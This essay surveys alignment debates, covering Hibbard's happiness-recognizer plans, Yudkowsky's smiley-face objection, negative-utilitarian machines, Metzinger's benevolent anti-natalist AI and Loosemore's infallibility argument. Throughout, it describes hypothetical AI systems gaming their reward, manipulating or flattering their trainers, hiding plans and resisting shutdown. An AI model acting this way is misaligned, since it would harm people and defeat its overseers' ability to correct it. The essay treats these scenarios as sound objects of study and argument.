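In his 2008 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky quotes Hibbard's 2001 plan and asks whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". His argument starts with what a machine can learn from examples.

Suppose a picture has three pixels, each black or white. There are eight possible pictures, and 256 ways to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile". If people label four of the pictures, 16 ways of sorting still fit the labels. If they label seven, two ways still fit, and these differ on the eighth picture. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, does the same count for black-and-white pictures 256 pixels wide and 256 high. There are 2^65,536 such pictures, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number. A training set could cover only a tiny fraction of the pictures, so the machine has to generalize to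 the rest. How it generalizes depends on its design, and it may not sort them as we would.

The examples also come from a time when the machine is weak. Yudkowsky points out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is killing, because nobody was on life support then. In the same way, nobody training Hibbard's recognizer would have come across the things that a superintelligence could build. Here are two rules that the recognizer might have learned:

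| What the recognizer sees | In the training examples? | Rule A: a smiling person | Rule B: anything shaped like a smiling face |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smiling woman | Yes | Smile | Smile |
| A frowning man | Yes | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| A cat | Yes | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| A smiley face built from a few molecules | No | Not a smile | Smile |

The examples give no reason to prefer rule A. If the recognizer has learned rule B, the machine behaves well while it is weak, because pleasing people is the only way it can get smiles. Once it can build things out of molecules, making smileys takes far fewer resources than making people happy, so it makes smileys. Everybody would then frown, and the frowns would count against the machine, but trillions of smileys would outweigh a few billion frowns.

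### Did the army's tank detector exist?

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers took 100 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of the photos, and it sorted the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Testing it on the other half couldn't reveal this because those photos had the same flaw.

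The tank story is probably false. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation on gwern.net, concludes that it "probably never happened". *Detecting Tanks* traces it to a text printed in 1992, which already calls it a legend. The computer scientist Ed Fredkin has claimed that it grew out of a remark he made at a meeting in Los Angeles decades ago. Someone had presented a network that could detect tanks, and Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. In his version, the tanks were in the sunny picture. If he is right, the story began as a guess that no army test ever confirmed.

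Yudkowsky called the story a parable that might or might not be fact, so it isn't evidence of how often networks fail this way. His argument doesn't depend on it, though. Good test results give a statistical guarantee only for new cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, and a galaxy controlled by a superintelligence would be unlike the world where people took the training photos.

Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same photos. That is a fair point about size, but Hibbard could have answered that a few photos of tanks in sunshine would have fixed the army's problem, just as a few smileys labelled "not a smile" would rule out rule B. Adding examples works for any mistake somebody has thought of, but it doesn't help with others, such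 as accepting a lifelike doll or a face grown in a vat, unless the machine generalizes from the smileys the way people would.

### Can a machine rule the galaxy and not know a smiley from a face?

Hibbard (2006) mainly argued, in *Reply to AIRisk*, that the scenario contradicts itself because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley from a human face. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore later made a similar complaint about such thought experiments in general.

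Yudkowsky answered that nobody gives the machine its code to review and send back if it seems wrong, because "The AI *is* the code." In an email on 12 June 2006, he agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a face. But he argued that whether a smiley should count as a smile depends on what the person asking wants, which the picture can't show. *Magical Categories* gives the example of someone sorting artworks, who might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, though she is only paint.

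The smiley-face objection holds against Hibbard's 2001 plan. He wanted "relatively simple machines" to learn to recognize happiness first, and engineers would then build the resulting recognizer, unchanged, into a much more intelligent machine. If that recognizer mistook smileys for happy people, smileys would increase the more intelligent machine's reward even if it knew they were not people.

Hibbard had a better argument for his revised plan. On 15 June, he wrote that people agree very widely on what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. The 2004 version gives the recognizer exactly that reward. If the recognizer counted a smiley as a person, people could object immediately, and it would learn from the objection.

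Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two versions. He thought the revised machine would build molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" and count the chirps as agreement. But the recognizer accepts agreement only from the humans it currently recognizes, so the speakers would first have to pass as human.

A more convincing objection is that the part of the machine that acts would score higher with a lenient recognizer, so it would have a reason to influence the people who train the recognizer. It could flatter or frighten them, or show them only the cases where they would give answers that suited it. People might then sincerely agree to a bad definition of happiness. Developers have seen a mild form of this influence in chatbots trained on users' approval, which tend to flatter.

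The two also argued about which version Yudkowsky should criticize. On 7 June, Hibbard rejected his own 2001 idea of fixing the recognizer and listed six conditions for a fair test, including these:

- The machine recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning.
- It doesn't gain by killing unhappy people or by changing the size of the population.
- Unhappiness counts for more than happiness.
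- The machine models what gives each person long-term happiness, and how people affect one another.

Yudkowsky compared Hibbard's revision to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic, and kept the 2001 passage because it was easier for outsiders to follow. He offered to mention the revision in a footnote. He also said he had singled Hibbard out because he had found the passage in a peer-reviewed AI journal. It actually came from VisFiles, a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics* that Hibbard usually wrote himself, as his farewell column, *Goodbye* (2003), shows. Hibbard had a good case, because a critic who wants to show that a kind of proposal fails should test its best version, and Yudkowsky was criticizing one that Hibbard had already dropped.

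### What if the recognizer were perfect?

*Magical Categories* also considers a recognizer that makes no mistakes. Even if Hibbard taught a machine exactly which facial expressions he would call a smile, it would behave well only while it was weak. Once it was powerful, Yudkowsky says, it would tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies. This is close to Bostrom's paralysed grins, and better training examples would not prevent it, because the flaw is in the goal of producing smiles.

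But Hibbard's recognizer was supposed to detect happiness, and smiles were only part of its evidence. In June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, objected that even such a machine could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard pointed out that his machine would value long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. Powell answered that leaving the pleasure centres on would count as long-term satisfaction too, and that no patch to the goal of making humans happy would be enough. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognize this as long-term life satisfaction. He said they see it in people who are physically and socially active and have love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation, and that the machine would share that view.

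Hibbard's reply rules out the electrodes if the recognizer is as good as he assumes, but it doesn't rule out subtler changes. For example, a composer might be active, loved and busy but never satisfied with her work. The machine could raise her score by altering her brain so that any tune she wrote delighted her. A recognizer that correctly judged her long-term satisfaction would register the increase.

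### The error Hibbard admitted

In the spring of 2012 Hibbard was still optimistic, arguing in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed that it would be able to learn them but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

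That September, Hibbard withdrew the idea behind all earlier versions of his proposal in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He wrote that the machine would "maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans", because altered people would be easier to satisfy. He called this an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter had described in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011. He still thought Yudkowsky's claim about the smiley faces was wrong, but said his own admission had made it moot.

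The error is about whose opinion counts. In this invented example, the composer rates two futures from 0 to 1, both as she is now and as she would be in each future.

| Future | Rating by the composer today | Rating by the composer in that future |
|---|---|---|
| She has more time and better musicians | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The machine alters her so that any tune delights her | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A machine that scores each future by how satisfied people would be in it uses the last column, so it alters her. If it scored the futures by her present judgement, it would find her better musicians instead. Muehlhauser and Helm found the same problem with satisfying desires. In their example, the machine rewires two sisters who both want to win a race.

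The smiley-face objection doesn't matter if the only question is whether the 2001 plan was safe, since both men ended up thinking it wasn't. But the two errors need different fixes. A perfect recognizer would not protect the composer, and scoring futures by her present judgement would not help if the machine counted a smiley as a composer. Hibbard's admission therefore doesn't show whether Yudkowsky was right about the smileys.

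Hibbard's and Yudkowsky's positions had also moved closer together. Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, still cited the 2001 column and the emails, but he recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as a starting point. Both men thought a machine should learn values from people, but they still disagreed about how hard that would be.

### A machine that learns before it acts

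Hibbard published his replacement in the same month as his admission. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) starts from a circular problem. Learning human values accurately takes a powerful machine, but a powerful machine isn't safe until it has learned them. Hibbard proposes using one machine that only learns and another that acts.

The learning machine watches people go about their lives and talk to many separate AI systems of roughly human ability. It then looks for the computer program that best explains everything it has seen, which is the program *q* with the highest value of

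P(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−|*q*|)

where *h* is the record of observations, P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce that record, and |*q*| is the program's length in bits. The second factor favours short programs. A program ten bits longer than its rival has to make the observations about a million times more probable to win. The result is a model of the world that includes a model of each person.

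Hibbard proves that this machine will report its model accurately and do nothing else. It can't change the record, which is complete before its search starts, and it doesn't predict the effects of its report, so it has nothing to gain by interfering. He says the result may seem obvious. The proof covers the design as he defines it, and he later acknowledged that nobody could compute that design in practice.

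The acting machine starts with a list of everyone alive at that moment. To judge a possible future, it lets a simulation of each listed person, as that person is today, explore the future and rate it from 0 to 1. The score for the future is

*U* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*r*)

where *N* is the number of people on the list, *r* is each person's rating, and *f* is a function that rises more and more slowly. If *f* is the square root, raising somebody's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.13 to the sum, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only about 0.05, so the machine does better by helping the people who are worst off.

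This deals with the admitted error, because altering the composer can't change what she thinks today. Since the list is fixed, the machine also gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. The design handles the smileys better than the earlier versions do, because a simulated person who explored a galaxy full of them would presumably rate it close to 0. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, gave the paper its prize for the best safety paper at the conference.

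Hibbard admits that he can't prove the acting machine would avoid every unintended behaviour, but he thinks it would not wipe people out, because every sane person rates human extinction close to the minimum. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he had first said that people rate extinction as the worst outcome, then changed this to nearly the worst when Muehlhauser pointed out that many people think some fates are worse than death. Muehlhauser also asked what would count as a human, and the list answers this only for people alive when the machine starts.

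If the list never changes, children born later have no say, and everybody else is held to the opinions they had on the first day. Hibbard thinks the machine should update the list and the values regularly, but says this could be risky too. One risk is that a machine that expected its goal to change might try to stop people from changing their minds.

The ratings are also a proxy for how good a future is to live in. Hibbard concedes that the simulated people see each future only briefly and don't live in it. A machine that searched every possible future for the highest ratings might find one that impresses visitors but is miserable for its residents, perhaps with the misery hidden from them. This would be a less absurd version of the smiley-face problem, because the machine would be producing whatever its judges score highest.

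The design is closer to what Bostrom calls indirect normativity than to a simple objective, since Hibbard specifies how the machine should find out what people value. In a 2019 essay, Hibbard says the design's ideas are very similar to those in *Human Compatible*, a book published that year by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Hibbard leaves open how people today would rate a future in which their values had changed.

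### Does the objection need the smiley faces?

Some readers who agreed with Yudkowsky disliked his smiley-face example. One commenter on *Magical Categories* called it one of the stupidest he could have chosen and suggested a machine that drugs the water supply and makes everyone profoundly content. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought forming reliable abstractions was a key part of intelligence. He wrote that a superintelligent machine might fill the world with happy faces if that were its goal, but it wouldn't do so by confusing faces with happy people, because "It's not that stupid." Yudkowsky replied that a machine that didn't confuse them would still pursue the faces, which was bad news for Hibbard's plan.

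Yudkowsky was right about that, and his reply doesn't depend on smileys. If the recognizer misjudges one in a million of the kinds of thing a superintelligence could build, and the machine considers a billion kinds, the recognizer will misjudge about 1,000 of them. Most of those mistakes may be harmless, such as mistaking a happy person for a sad one. But if even one gives something worthless a higher score than a happy person, a machine that searches thoroughly will find that thing and build it, whether it is a smiley, a doll or something nobody has imagined.

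The prediction that the machine would fill the galaxy with smileys is a guess, because nobody knows which mistakes a recognizer would make. It is a poor guess in one respect, because mistaking a smiley for a happy face is among the easiest errors to foresee and train a recognizer to avoid. The example made it easy for Hibbard to argue about whether a machine could be so foolish, when the real issue was what the machine would be rewarded for.

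The example's absurdity helps make the recognizer's failure clear, because nobody thinks a molecular smiley is happy, whereas a convinced hedonist might welcome the drug in the water. Yudkowsky kept using the example, including in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015).

The objection refuted the 2001 plan, in which engineers fix a recognizer and a much stronger machine then searches for whatever the recognizer scores highest. It did not refute the 2004 version, because Yudkowsky never explained how the speakers would come to count as people. That version failed because of the flaw Hibbard admitted, which would remain even if the machine never mistook anything for a smile.

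## What would a machine told to minimize suffering do?

Hibbard wanted machines to produce something good, but a designer might think it safer to ask them only to reduce suffering. Although people disagree about what makes a good life, nearly everyone thinks agony is bad, and a machine that cured diseases and relieved pain would be very welcome.

The moral theory behind this goal is negative utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. The idea is usually credited to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to replace the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, gave the theory its name and its best-known objection. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would suffer at least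 a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it.

If the only goal is to minimize suffering, a murderer benefits his victim. The murder needn't even be painless, since the toothache and illness ahead of the victim would usually cause more suffering than a moment's pain from a dagger.

Besides minimizing suffering, Popper had listed two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. The second might seem to rule out killing everybody, since a ruler who did so would presumably be a tyrant. Smart answered that we resist even kindly tyrants because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and this ruler would leave nobody alive to suffer it.

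In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord reports that Popper accepted Smart's conclusion as far as it went, but said he had only been offering a rule of thumb for public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* says that this misreads Popper, who called the fight against suffering a duty. Both agree that Popper was not a utilitarian. If minimizing suffering is only a rule of thumb, a politician can drop it when following it would be monstrous, but a machine that has it as a final goal can't.

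### No humans, no human suffering

Smart's ruler already has the weapon, but a superintelligence might have to invent one. Muehlhauser and Helm think a machine whose final goal was to minimize human suffering would invent one and kill everybody painlessly: "no humans, no human suffering".

Suppose, using invented figures, that the world has 40 units of suffering a year and will last another 1,000 years, for a total of 40,000 units. If the machine cures most disease, suffering falls to 10 units a year, or 10,000 in total. In an empty world, the total is zero. Better medicine would narrow the gap, but the empty world would still have less suffering if people had even one headache a year.

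The machine might not kill anyone for a long time. Suppose curing diseases would leave 10,000 units of suffering, while a failed attempt to kill everyone would start a war and leave 100,000. If the attempt has a probability *p* of success, the expected suffering is (1 − *p*) × 100,000, which is less than 10,000 only if *p* is above 90%. Until the machine was that confident, it would do better to keep curing diseases, and people would have good reason to think its goal was a good one.

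### How much should happiness count?

Smart thought a utilitarian could defend the human race by pointing to the happiness in the lives the weapon would cut short. We can give happiness a weight *w* and score each world as *w* × happiness − suffering. Suppose people enjoy 50 units of happiness a year, whether or not the machine cures disease.

| World | Suffering | Happiness | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 0.1 | Score if *w* = 1 |
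|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease continues | 40,000 | 50,000 | −40,000 | −35,000 | 10,000 |
| Most disease cured | 10,000 | 50,000 | −10,000 | −5,000 | 40,000 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cured world ranks above the empty one when *w* is above 0.2, and the world with disease does when *w* is above 0.8. A machine that counted suffering four times as heavily as happiness (*w* = 0.25) would therefore keep us if it could cure us and kill us if it couldn't. A high enough *w* stops the machine from choosing the empty world, but then it has a reason to replace us with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

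Choosing *w* is hard because nobody has a common unit for happiness and suffering. According to an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, most of us would not accept minutes of torture in exchange for as many minutes of any joy. That may be a reason to lower *w*, or it may only mean that torture is more intense than any joy, in which case the figure for happiness is too high.

Ord thinks a negative utilitarian can put happiness and suffering on one scale only by asking how much each contributes to a person's wellbeing. The theory then works against people's own interests. Suppose everybody would gladly accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. If happiness has a weight *w* of 0.1, the trade scores 10 × 0.1 − 5 = −4, so a machine following the theory would have to prevent it, although it makes everyone better off. Ord's everyday examples of such trades include going to the gym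 and sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) replies that a healthy person at the gym may not be suffering at all, and that exercise prevents worse suffering later. He is probably right about the gym, but Ord's trade of 5 for 10 assumes that the suffering is real. Knutsson also argues that the lack of a common unit is equally a problem for ordinary utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering equally.

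Ord also considers a version in which happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. A machine with this goal would allow pinpricks but empty any world in which it expected even one case of extreme agony. Ord objects that if we line up pains from a pinprick to agony, each barely worse than the last, a tiny step somewhere in the line must make an infinite difference. Knutsson answers that the boundary can be vague, just as no single hair makes the difference between being bald and not. Even if this answers Ord's objection, a utility function has to give every case a number, so a programmer would still have to decide how the machine treats the vague cases.

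### Five versions of the goal

| What the machine must minimize | What it would have reason to do |
|---|---|
| Human suffering | Kill all humans painlessly |
| The suffering of all sentient beings | Kill the animals too, and stop sentient life from evolving again |
| Average suffering | Get rid of those who suffer most, or create minds that never suffer |
| Suffering that people have not consented to | Kill all humans painlessly |
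| Suffering, without killing anyone | Prevent births, or keep everyone unconscious |

A machine that counted only human suffering would have no reason to avoid making other beings suffer. Counting all suffering would fix this, but it would give the machine a reason to kill animals as well as humans. Killing only the humans might increase suffering, because wild animals would have more room and nobody would be left to help them. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) collects such considerations and adds that beings that suffer could evolve again on Earth after all of them were gone. To prevent this, the machine would have to stay and guard the dead planet. It would also have a reason to search for life elsewhere.

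Minimizing average suffering gives strange results. If ten people suffer 10 units each, the average is 10. If the machine creates 990 minds that never suffer, the average falls to 0.1, although the ten people are no better off. The programmers would also have to define the average for an empty world, where it is zero divided by zero. If they defined it as zero, killing everybody would again achieve the machine's goal. Roger Chao has proposed a theory based on the average frustration of people's preferences. In a forum discussion of it, *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, said he didn't understand why the average should matter.

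Ignoring suffering that people accept, such as a climber's aching muscles, doesn't save humanity either, because it gives no value to being alive. Suppose 10 units of suffering a year remain in the cured world, and people consent to 7 of them. The other 3 add up to 3,000 units over 1,000 years, while an empty world has none.

People would be safer if the machine needed their consent to the whole outcome. A guest essay on Reducing Suffering argues that a machine built to satisfy preferences would not kill everyone, because nobody wants that. But it would have to respect people's current preferences, since otherwise it could change them.

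A machine forbidden to kill would still have other options. If it made everyone infertile and the population shrank steadily to nothing over 100 years, total suffering would be about 500 units instead of 10,000. Putting everyone into a permanent dreamless sleep would reduce it almost to zero. The programmers could forbid both, but they would be adding bans one at a time, as Bostrom's programmer did with smiles.

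Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, changes what counts as bad instead. His revised negative utilitarianism focuses on people's needs, including a need for autonomy, and he offers it as a way to avoid a duty to end all life. Killing people against their will violates their autonomy, but a machine that only added up frustrated needs might still do it, because one enormous violation would prevent 1,000 years of smaller ones. Autonomy would protect people only if the machine could not violate it to prevent other harms.

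### Would ordinary utilitarianism do better?

Philosophers have often used Smart's objection to argue that utilitarians should count happiness as well as suffering. Knutsson replies that ordinary utilitarianism could also require killing everybody, if happier beings would take their place. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described this objection in 1984. Knutsson imagines a paradise with no suffering, where an ordinary utilitarian would have to kill the inhabitants to make room for slightly happier ones.

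In some cases an ordinary utilitarian would kill everyone and a negative utilitarian would not. Suppose the cured world, with 10,000 units of suffering and 50,000 of happiness, could be replaced by a population with 30,000 of suffering and 100,000 of happiness. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 40,000 to 70,000, so an ordinary utilitarian would kill and replace everyone. If those were the only two choices, a negative utilitarian would refuse, because suffering would triple.

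Knutsson finds killing to create more happiness more objectionable than killing to prevent suffering. We sometimes accept killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder a bystander. Creating more happiness doesn't seem a good enough reason. An ordinary utilitarian might answer that fewer situations would call for killing and replacing everyone than for simply killing everyone, but Knutsson points out that nobody has explained how to count the situations.

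I think Knutsson's reply succeeds against anyone who treats Smart's ruler as a reason to become an ordinary utilitarian. But it shows only that ordinary utilitarianism is a dangerous goal for a machine too, which doesn't make negative utilitarianism any safer.

Knutsson also gives reasons why killing everybody would rarely be the best choice in practice, but most of them are weaker for a superintelligence than for a person. People who want to reduce suffering should respect what others value because they need others' cooperation, which a machine that nobody could resist would not need. Knutsson also warns that using AI to end human life could backfire, because the AI might spread through space and create vast numbers of beings that suffer. That is a good reason for a person not to build such an AI, but a machine told to minimize suffering would try not to create those beings.

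Another of his reasons might apply to a machine. In a very large universe, other agents probably face similar choices, and what one agent does is some evidence of what similar agents will do. If a machine overrides everybody else's values, it should expect similar agents to override its own. This could restrain it, but only if it reasons this way and thinks there are enough such agents.

Many people who give priority to suffering don't think minimizing it is the only goal. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that someone can think suffering matters more than happiness and also hold other values that forbid destroying the world. That answers Smart's objection for such a person. To get the same protection from a machine, its designers would have to add those values to its goal, which would then no longer be simple.

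### Metzinger's benevolent machine

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that arrives at the goal of minimizing suffering by its own reasoning, unlike the machines in the examples so far, which are given that goal. It respects our interests and is better than we are at moral reasoning, and people accept it as an authority on ethics. It knows that we value happiness, but it finds that living creatures suffer far more than they realize, and that we think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier. It concludes that we value minimizing suffering even more than happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

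Metzinger thinks we could not accept this because of what he calls "existence bias". Evolution has made us do almost anything to go on living, even when it isn't in our interest. He expects people would immediately declare war on such a machine.

Metzinger uses the scenario to show that a machine could reach anti-natalism, the view that it is bad to bring new people into existence, out of genuine compassion and without any technical mistake. He says that the scenario is not a prediction, and he doesn't offer it as a design. Anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children, and would not kill anyone. Metzinger also wants us to examine our own moral intuitions, so he asks how we would argue against the machine if it gently explained its findings.

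One objection is that the machine's findings might be wrong. Metzinger concedes that his premise about how much we suffer could be false, or that we could make it false. In his "Scenario 2", the machine helps us change our brains so that our lives are worth living, though he notes wild animals would still suffer.

Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, thinks the problem starts with the assumption that a machine could simply be good at ethics. Its makers would have to decide what "ethics" means before the machine began. If it learned our values only from the choices we make, it could never conclude that we were biased towards existing. If it tried to work out what we would want after more thought, the answer would depend on how its makers told it to resolve our inconsistencies. So the machine's conclusion might reflect its makers' decisions more than anything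 it discovered about us.

This is a strong objection to treating the machine as an authority, but it also affects Bostrom's alternative of letting a machine work out what to value. Such a machine could reach a conclusion that nearly everyone rejects, and people would then have to decide whether they had set it up wrongly or had learned something unwelcome. Gloor asks whether we would rule out Metzinger's conclusion in advance.

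Gloor gives great weight to reducing suffering, but he would not build a machine that served only that aim. He wants a compromise that people with many different values support, that involves comparatively little suffering, and that includes safeguards in case the plan fails. He thinks the need for broad support most probably rules out ending humanity, while Scenario 2 could qualify if enough people liked the details. He thinks it would be uncooperative to object if some people's utopia included rock climbing, with its sore muscles and moments of fear.

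## Would a superintelligence not understand what was meant?

To kill everyone painlessly, a machine would have to predict what people would do, hide its plans from them and outwit anyone who tried to stop it. A machine that knew people that well would surely also know that the people who told it to minimize suffering did not want to die.

This is the most common objection to the failure stories, and it applies to nearly all of them, from the paralysed grins to the paperclips. It assumes only that a superintelligence could interpret an instruction at least as well as a ten-year-old, not that intelligence would make it kind. Hibbard raised it against the smiley faces, and Richard Loosemore turned it into a general argument.

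### Loosemore's infallible machine

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) takes its title from an example by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote that a machine told to maximize pleasure might put everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The paper also discusses Muehlhauser's story of a machine that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says we would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet Muehlhauser calls the machine that proposes it superintelligent.

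Loosemore thinks these stories seem plausible only because the people telling them picture one kind of machine, which he calls a "Canonical Logical AI". It stores its knowledge as statements built from symbols, each standing for something definite in the world. It also has a list of goal statements, which it breaks into smaller goals, and a utility function to maximize. The people telling the stories then assume that once this machine reaches a conclusion, no evidence can make it suspect its own reasoning, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

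A superintelligence would know that the doctrine is false. It would know that abstract symbols such as "happiness" have vague boundaries, that its probabilities could be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short. So its programmers could tell it that its reasoning sometimes goes wrong and that the dopamine drip is a perfect example. Loosemore says the stories work only if the machine answers that it doesn't care. He thinks a machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it weren't would contradict itself, and would probably notice this and redesign itself.

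Loosemore expects the AI to turn itself into a "swarm relaxation" system, in which a great many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Friends choosing a restaurant do something similar when they weigh price, distance and one person's dislike of fish without making any of these absolute. A goal such as "make people happy" would be one influence among thousands, and the fact that people were screaming would be another. He notes that nobody has built a Canonical Logical AI with general intelligence, while about seven billion human beings are already swarm relaxation systems.

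This is a good reason not to assume that only one design is possible. But some of those seven billion people have pursued a single aim at everyone else's expense, so the design doesn't guarantee restraint.

### What would the protest change?

The usual reply is that Loosemore has confused a machine's beliefs with its goals. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum discussion of a longer version of his paper, opens with this reply. The machine can understand the protest and update its beliefs but still go ahead, because its programmers never gave it the goal of doing what they want.

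Suppose two machines are choosing between the drip and helping people lead good lives. The first scores a plan by how much dopamine it produces, which is 100 for the drip and 60 for good lives. The second scores a plan by what its programmers meant. At first it is 90% sure that they meant dopamine and 10% sure that they meant good lives, in which case the drip would score 0 and good lives 100. The programmers then protest, and the second machine becomes 99% sure that they meant good lives. (All the figures are invented.)

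| What the machine scores | Drip | Good lives |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine, before the protest | 100 | 60 |
| Dopamine, after the protest | 100 | 60 |
| What the programmers meant, before the protest | 90 | 64 |
| What the programmers meant, after the protest | 1 | 99.6 |

The first machine can be as humble as Loosemore wants. It can recheck whether the drip raises dopamine and accept that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake, but neither affects its score. The second machine behaves as Loosemore expects only because someone gave it a different goal.

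Loosemore answered that he had coined the doctrine's name for exactly this behaviour, in which a machine follows the literal reading of its goal despite overwhelming evidence that its plan defeats the goal's purpose. He also said that Steve Omohundro, whose work on the drives of advanced AI he had criticized, had agreed at the workshop that such machines would follow the doctrine.

Another participant thought the two sides meant different things by "goal". MIRI's defenders include every detail in the goal, as if the programmers had written "make humans happy" and attached a petabyte of data on what that means. Loosemore thinks of a goal as a rough statement whose details the machine should settle later, partly by asking people. If the goal is rough, the drip is a misreading that a clever machine would correct, but if the goal includes the details, the drip may be exactly what the goal specifies.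 Which description fits depends on what the programmers build.

Loosemore concedes in the same discussion that certain planning mechanisms would produce the crazy behaviour in the stories. He isn't worried, because he thinks such a machine would have behaved incoherently throughout its development and would never have learned enough to outsmart anyone. That would be true of a machine confused about the world, since its plans would keep failing. But the first machine in the table needn't be confused. While it is weak, it can raise dopamine only by doing things people enjoy, so it would look like a success.

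### Knowing and caring

Bostrom had already considered this objection in *Superintelligence*. He imagines a reader protesting that a superintelligent machine must know we didn't want it to turn us into a recording of one drugged minute, repeated endlessly. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", he replies. But its final goal is to make us happy, and that goal doesn't include what its programmers meant when they wrote the code. It would care about their intentions only as a means, for example to keep them from switching it off.

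People also keep their desires after they understand the process that produced them. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex leads to children. People who learn this don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

Yudkowsky (2015) argues in *The Value Loading Problem* that an agent's preferences contain information that its beliefs don't. For any mind that prefers a happy civilization to a universe of paperclips, he says, we can imagine a slightly different mind with the opposite preference. He traces the point to the philosopher David Hume, who noticed in 1739 that writers slip from saying how the world is to saying how it ought to be.

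The programmers might therefore try to make the machine care about their intentions. Computer scientists have long called this "Do What I Mean". Yudkowsky warned in a 2011 paper, which Loosemore quotes, that somebody has to write that instruction in code too, and could get it wrong. He thought it was an extremely good idea for the machine to check its code against the programmers' intentions. But if its goal were to maximize their satisfaction with the code, it might satisfy them more by rewiring their brains than by improving the code.

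Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before asking. That is a fair question about a rule that says "ask first", but Yudkowsky was describing a quantity to maximize, which a machine can raise without asking anyone. One reader of the longer paper pointed out that even a machine that asked before every step could get permission for something that looks harmless, such as building tiny machines to increase happiness, and then use them to control the programmers.

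### Before or after the goal is in place

In his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues against giving a machine a rough goal and telling it to adopt a better one once it is clever enough to know what people really want. Programmers would write only a much simpler program, which Bensinger calls a seed, and it would improve itself into a superintelligence. The instruction to adopt better values later has to go into the seed, which can't yet understand it. The programmers would have to give the seed some test for "better values", and if the test were slightly wrong, the seed would grow into a superintelligence that used the wrong test. By then the machine might understand the mistake, but it would have no reason to correct it.

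The objection therefore combines three questions:

- Does the machine understand what people meant?
- Does it understand this early enough for its designers to use that understanding when they set its goal?
- Does the understanding steer what it does?

Loosemore's critics readily answer yes to the first question for any superintelligence, but a yes to that question alone doesn't make the machine safe. Bensinger's argument assumes the answer to the second is no, and Bostrom's reply concerns the third.

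### What language models changed

The question of timing became much more important when language models could discuss human values in ordinary language well before anyone had built a superintelligence. Barnett argued in 2023 that this should lead people at MIRI to conclude that aligning AI is easier than they had thought.

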